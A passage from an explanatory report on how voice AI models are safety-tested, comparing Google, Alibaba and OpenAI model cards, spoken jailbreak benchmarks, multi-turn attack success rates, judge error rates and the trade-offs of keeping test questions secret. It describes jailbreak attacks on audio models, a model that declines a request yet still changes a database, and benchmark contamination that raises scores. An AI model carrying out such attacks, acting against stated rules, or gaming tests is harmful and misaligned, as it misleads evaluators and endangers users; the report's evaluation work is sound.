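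OpenAI may have published more elsewhere. *Model Drop*, in the newsletter handyai, reports that a system card came out with the model. The announcement doesn't mention one, and OpenAI's page of safety documents shows only recent updates, so it doesn't show whether the newsletter is right.

### Google's outside testers

Outside firms ran two of the three benchmarks in Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Scale AI ran Audio MultiChallenge, Artificial Analysis ran Big Bench Audio, and Google itself ran ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a series of linked steps to book travel. These are the results with the model's high reasoning setting:

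| Benchmark | Run by | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Previous Gemini live model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio MultiChallenge | Scale AI | 36.1% | 21.5% |
| Big Bench Audio | Artificial Analysis | 95.9% | 90.7% |
| ComplexFuncBench, spoken | Google | 90.8% | 71.5% |

All three measure ability. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a companion document to the card, links to the two firms' public leaderboards, where readers can check the scores. The card's chart for Big Bench Audio also shows competitors' scores, including 97.0% for Step-Audio R1.1, which beat Google's model, 92.9% for xAI's Grok Voice Agent and 86.6% for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic. Customers can use these results, all from one independent firm, to compare several companies' voice models on reasoning, but the card offers no such comparison for refusals.

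Google DeepMind describes its safety testing in general terms. It lists automated and human evaluations during and after training, further evaluations by specialist teams, and a review before release. The policies behind these evaluations cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google doesn't give the number of tests or the failure rate for any of these subjects, or say whether testers spoke to the model or typed.

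Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the risks and safeguards of Flash Live, which is built on that model. Even detailed scores for Gemini 3 Pro would not show how Flash Live behaves, because further training for live conversation could have made it more or less likely to refuse.

Google's travel test shows that a spoken safety test would not be hard to set up. For that test, Google converted the written questions in ComplexFuncBench to speech, sent them to the model through the interface that outside developers use, and applied the published scoring method. Google could do the same with a public list of harmful requests, or skip the conversion by downloading VoiceBench's recordings. Scoring would take more care, because deciding whether a reply is harmful is harder than checking a booking, but Google's specialist teams already make such judgments.

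The August card covers Gemini models that translate or transcribe live speech. Google DeepMind describes their safety testing in almost the same words as in March, again without scores. The lack of a refusal rate matters less for these models, because a translator's job is to pass on what people say. A translator that refused to repeat a threat could put the listener in danger. Google acknowledges that its translation model can struggle to detect the language when a speaker has a non-native accent, and that some background sound may get past its noise filter. A useful safety test for such a model would check whether these weaknesses cause dangerous mistranslations, for instance of a dose or a warning.

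### Alibaba's public and private questions

Alibaba's safety tests for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime include a competitor's model and some questions that anyone can obtain. The public questions come from Do-Not-Answer, a list of 939 written prompts that a responsible assistant should not simply comply with, and from a Chinese counterpart with 2,726. The private questions form two sets of 200 conversations, one in Chinese and one in English, that try to get a harmful answer over several turns. In all four tests the models received speech and replied in text:

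| Model | Safe replies, public English | Safe replies, public Chinese | Attack success rate, private English | Attack success rate, private Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 95.0% | 90.6% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 91.8% | 83.5% | 63.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT‑Realtime‑2 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| SeedDuplex 1.2.6.1 | 78.0% | 69.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% |

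The older Qwen model did slightly better than GPT‑Realtime‑2 on the public questions in both languages, but was about twice as likely to give in to the attacks. So the public part of Alibaba's testing, which outsiders can at least approximate, was a poor guide to this model's results on the attacks, which only Alibaba can reproduce.

Alibaba's new model did better than GPT‑Realtime‑2 in all four columns. The differences on the public questions and the 16-point difference on the Chinese attacks are too large to be chance. The 6.5-point difference on the English attacks could easily be chance with 200 conversations.

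The comparison also calls for caution because Alibaba wrote the attack sets and had an interest in the outcome. The success rate of the Chinese attacks fell by more than 54 points between two versions of Alibaba's model, which could mean that the new version is much more robust or that its training included similar conversations. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* doesn't analyze whether test material leaked into the training data, and it acknowledges that comparing two releases can't show which change in training made the difference.

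Alibaba tested GPT‑Realtime‑2 at its low reasoning setting, which is OpenAI's default. This is a fair way to estimate what most developers get, but a higher setting might have given safer answers. OpenAI's session classifiers may also have stopped some of the attacks.

A small test with human testers ranked the two models in the opposite order. Five testers each held one conversation in each of ten risk categories, adapting their approach to the model's replies. An automatic judge rated 48 of the 50 conversations with GPT‑Realtime‑2 as safe, compared with 46 of the 50 with Alibaba's model. A difference of two conversations is weak evidence that OpenAI's model is safer, but it is a reason not to treat Alibaba's lead in the automated tests as final. Alibaba deserves credit for publishing the result.

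The testers made Alibaba's model fail in 8% of conversations, while the fixed attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time. This is surprising because live testers are often better than a fixed list at finding weaknesses. The private sets may contain attacks that already worked on earlier models, or the two tests may have used different standards for failure.

Alibaba also grouped its combined single-question and multi-turn results by subject. GPT‑Realtime‑2 replied safely in 87.8% of cases about illegal activities, but in only 74.7% of those about mental health crises and 71.6% of those about emotional dependence. In OpenAI's tests, GPT‑Live‑1 had its lowest scores on the same two subjects. The models and questions differ, but both companies' results suggest that current voice models are better at refusing to help with a crime than at handling a vulnerable user.

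### Refusals and interruptions, tested apart

Alibaba used a public benchmark, Full-Duplex-Bench, to test how its full-duplex model handles interruptions. On one part of the benchmark, the new version responded to background speech 13% of the time, down from 73% for the previous version, which is useful progress for an assistant in a busy room. Alibaba tested safety separately, with spoken questions and written replies, so the tester had no spoken answer to interrupt. Together, the tests don't show whether the model becomes easier to jailbreak when somebody talks over it.

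Alibaba also trains its model on another kind of refusal, using simulated businesses that each have their own rules, tools and database. If a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the model has to decline, give a reason and leave the database unchanged. The scoring program checks the database as well as the conversation, so a model that declines but makes the change anyway fails. Most audio jailbreak tests check only the reply and would miss the change. Alibaba uses this method for business rules rather than harmful requests, but it would suit a public test of assistants that use tools.

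Alibaba also ran VoiceBench and reports overall scores of 92.7 for its new model and 83.4 for GPT‑Realtime‑2. It does not report a separate refusal rate for either model, although it did for Qwen2.5-Omni in 2025. Alibaba notes that its overall scores may not cover the whole benchmark, so it may have left out the safety part. If it did run that part, it could have added a column with GPT‑Realtime‑2's spoken refusal rate, which outsiders could have checked with the same recordings.

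## Why did public tests come later, and does the delay show weak testing before launch?

The delay is weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's own testing. Outside researchers made the first large public test sets without OpenAI's questions, so the sets would have appeared at about the same time however well OpenAI had tested Advanced Voice Mode. Better evidence comes from June and July 2024, when OpenAI postponed the voice release and a newspaper reported that the company had rushed some of its safety tests.

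### When outsiders got access

OpenAI opened its Realtime API to outside developers on October 1, 2024, but that API was made for live conversation, and testers with a set of recordings need something simpler. On October 17, OpenAI began accepting recorded audio in ordinary API requests.

Basu Mallick and Korevec announced the Multimodal Live API, Google's counterpart to the Realtime API, on December 11 in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (2024). The API was experimental at first, and *Achieve real-time interaction* (Solovyev and Basu Mallick, 2025) described a preview version the following April.

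| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 14, 2024 | Amazon's team posts tests of SpeechGPT and its own models |
| May 29 to early June | Two academic groups release questions they played to ChatGPT by hand |
| July 30 | The first subscribers get Advanced Voice Mode |
| October 1 | Developers can stream live speech to GPT‑4o |
| October 17 | Developers can send GPT‑4o finished recordings |
| October 31 | The Monash team posts results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and four open models |
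| November 12 | VoiceBench adds GPT‑4o‑Audio |
| December 11 | Developers can stream live speech to Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| January 2025 | The first version of Jailbreak-AudioBench appears |

Nobody outside OpenAI published an automated test of GPT‑4o's audio before October because OpenAI was not yet accepting recordings. VoiceBench reported a result less than four weeks after it began doing so. The date Google opened its live interface matters less, because the Monash team had already sent spoken questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Researchers needed the live interface only to test live conversation.

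But access can't fully explain the delay. Open audio language models existed before the launches, and Amazon's team tested one in May. Another group could have recorded all 520 AdvBench requests that month, tried them on open models and kept them ready for GPT‑4o. VoiceBench appeared in October with results mostly for open models. Few researchers seem to have been working on the problem then, and a large benchmark takes months to build.

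Access doesn't explain the lack of interruption tests either. Both live interfaces supported interruptions from the start, but *DuplexJail*, which came out in 2026, still used only open models.

### The cost of speech

Speech costs more to make and process than text. At launch, OpenAI charged developers about 6 cents per minute of audio input and 24 cents per minute of audio output. VoiceBench's 520 harmful requests total about 43 minutes, so playing them to GPT‑4o would have cost less than $3, and half-minute spoken replies would have added about $62. A university group could afford that, but the first version of JALMBench had more than 268 hours of audio, and at the same price the input alone would have cost about $965 for one model.

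Recordings of human voices are much harder to get. For *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), 52 volunteers from seven European institutions recorded unsafe requests and stereotypes in five languages. Although the volunteers were researchers in speech or AI safety, only half agreed to let the team publish their recordings, which cut the set from 6,118 entries to 3,414.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5% of participants said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. Most felt more responsible for harmful words they spoke than for ones they wrote, and many worried that somebody would recognize their voice. Some also had trouble finding a private place to record. Researchers avoid these problems when they use typed questions instead of recordings.

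Cost is a good explanation for why the big public sets use synthetic speech. But a few hundred short synthetic recordings would not have been expensive, so cost does little to explain why there were only 30 or 40 basic questions to play to ChatGPT in the summer of 2024.

### Did OpenAI rush its tests?

The main evidence for this is a Washington Post report from July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to hurry through a new testing protocol before GPT‑4o's launch in May. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers did the evaluations in one week.

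A representative of the team responsible said that a week was enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The team had done practice runs in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested.

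The article concerns OpenAI's protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and never mentions voice. The May launch covered only text and images. OpenAI ran the protocol's tests on GPT‑4o's text abilities, and persuasion was the only category it also tested in audio. OpenAI describes testing throughout development with "a final sweep before model launch", so the compressed week of testing may have been that final sweep.

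Red teaming of the audio model continued until late June, about six weeks after the May launch, and the first subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode a month after that. The Post's reporting is therefore not evidence that OpenAI squeezed its voice testing into a week. Readers can easily misremember the story that way, partly because some coverage didn't specify which testing was rushed. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), published on July 12, opens by describing the rushed work only as the company's safety testing.

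The report is still relevant because it describes a company that let a launch date determine how long an important safety test could take. That is a reason to trust tests that outsiders can't check less, including those for voice. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Voice was missing from the May release, so she was probably referring partly to that. The report contains no evidence either way about Google and Gemini Live.

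### The postponement in June 2024

Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024) reproduces a June 25 post in which OpenAI announced that its trial of Advanced Voice Mode with a small group of subscribers would start a month late. The company still had to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse "certain content", and it also had to improve the user experience and prepare the infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time.

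News outlets gave these reasons different weight. VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT voice mode* (2024) quotes the whole post but presents refusals as the reason for the delay. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT*, a Bloomberg story, opens by citing both safety and the ability to handle millions of requests. OpenAI didn't say which problem mattered most. A trial with a small group hardly needs infrastructure for millions, so one of the other two reasons probably caused the delay.

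Under the original schedule, OpenAI would have released the feature to customers just as the outside red teamers were finishing. The postponement gave the company about a month to act on their last findings. This is decent evidence that OpenAI was willing to miss a public date, and that it didn't think the model's refusals were good enough in June.

It is not evidence that they were good enough in July. OpenAI published no before-and-after scores for that month. The "certain content" may not have been the harmful requests that jailbreak tests cover. The company also had to keep GPT‑4o from reproducing copyrighted music, for example. For the first limited release, it built filters against music and instructed the model not to sing at all.

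### Was it reasonable to reuse text tests?

OpenAI converted its existing questions to speech, which let it cover far more subjects than it could have with new ones. Its text and audio scores were close (0.95 and 0.93 in one version), which suggests that this worked for plain requests. VoiceBench later found much the same with questions that OpenAI hadn't chosen.

Some better tests were also impossible before launch. Half of the voice tests that OpenAI published for GPT‑Live in 2026 came from recordings of people using Advanced Voice Mode, which could not be made until people had the product. OpenAI picked cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled badly, so Advanced Voice Mode's low scores on those tests don't show that the 2024 tests missed problems on that scale.

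The match between text and audio does not cover noise or interruptions. OpenAI published no measurement of either, although adding noise takes only simple software and Amazon's team had done it by May 2024. Criticizing OpenAI for this omission is fairer than criticizing it for reusing text questions.

Other developers can't infer much about their own models from the match either. Savoldi and colleagues compared typed and spoken requests on eight recent models and found that speech generally led to more harmful or borderline replies, particularly from open models. Speech may not explain the whole difference, because the spoken requests came with a typed follow-up question while the typed ones were complete in themselves. But most of the open models also gave more harmful or borderline replies to the same typed requests when the team attached silence or noise. A developer who reuses text questions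 has to run them in audio too, as OpenAI did, rather than assume that the text score applies.

### Should developers release their questions?

Public lists such as AdvBench already contain blunt harmful requests, and recording them as audio gives a criminal nothing new. If OpenAI's audio questions were similar, releasing them would have created little risk of misuse. Releasing a collection of working jailbreaks is riskier, because people can copy them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sensibly distinguish between releases that merely document a weakness and those that make it much easier to exploit. They also point out that nobody can take back a mistaken release.

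The stronger case for secrecy is that it keeps the test useful. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and they can tune its replies to a public judge. Either would raise the score without making the model safer on other questions. Liao's team saw something similar with AEGIS, which scored better on a benchmark when it had been trained on other recordings from that benchmark.

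But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A well-known list of "harmful" questions included one about dating apps, and Chouldechova's team could point this out only because the list was public. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out why two versions of its GPT‑4o results disagree. Customers can't run OpenAI's questions on Gemini Live, or Google's on ChatGPT, so they can't use either company's private tests to choose between the products.

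Developers' own documents rarely make up for the lack of early public tests. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 11 described a safety evaluation and the languages it covered. Microsoft's Phi‑4-Multimodal had the broadest coverage, with eight languages tested in speech, but the test data was private. When Savoldi's team ran its own test, up to 44% of that model's replies were harmful or borderline, depending on the type of input. Many of the team's requests concerned stereotypes, which Microsoft's questions may not have covered in the same way, and "borderline" includes some fairly innocent replies. Still, the model did badly on an outside test even though its safety documentation was unusually thorough.

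A developer could compromise between full release and secrecy by releasing an old test set after replacing it, or by publishing a random sample and keeping the rest private. The RedVox team similarly had to release only half of its recordings because half of its volunteers withheld consent. The released half produced almost the same ranking of the eight models as the full set (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement).

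### Hidden questions run by a third party

Another compromise is for an outside organization to write the questions, keep them secret and test everybody's models. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops shared benchmarks for AI, does this for text. Its general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. MLCommons keeps all the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark private.

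Maple's team started with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and gave them to eight open models both as written and wrapped in known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The team calls this difference the "resilience gap".

| Published | Kept for authorized reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Models tested and their overall grades | Attack prompts and code |
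| Average results by type of harm and type of attack | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | The judge's component models and instructions |
| General method | Replies and human labels |

The judge has serious problems. Compared with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the harmful replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These rates can't hold for the full test, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and a larger share of harmful ones would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture, and this one flagged only 18.7% of the replies to jailbreaks. The labeled sample had 859 replies to just 15 of the original requests and may have contained unusually difficult cases, which an outsider with the replies could check. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and they deserve credit for publishing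 the error rates.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread the answers. Readers can't investigate these explanations. So far, outside scrutiny has included one member organization's review of the attack code, and wider access for trusted researchers depends on MLCommons.

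The benchmark tests only single typed requests, so it excludes audio and longer conversations. The other benchmarks in the family don't cover audio either. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in text, and jailbreak tests in text or in text with images. The organization also has a multimodal project for the kinds of input "people actually use", which could eventually include speech, but the page names no audio test.

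An audio version of the jailbreak benchmark would face two further difficulties with ChatGPT or Gemini Live. First, a closed voice model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every recording. All eight models in the existing benchmark are open, so a tester can run them without showing the questions to their developers. OpenAI says it doesn't train on what developers send through the Realtime API without explicit permission, but the test's secrecy would depend on that promise. Second, MLCommons' policy lets providers decline publication under some conditions. Providers of open models could do so only if a license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

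MLCommons has some ties to the companies it would be testing. Its list of organizations whose staff have worked on AI risk includes OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind. Their involvement gives it expertise and perhaps a better chance of cooperation, but an audio benchmark would need reviewers from outside those companies.

If a test uses human recordings, keeping it hidden also means volunteers don't have to let strangers download their voices. Savoldi's team considered a platform where developers could submit models for testing without anyone releasing the recordings. The platform would have let the team use all 6,118 entries, but they didn't have the long-term funding it needed.
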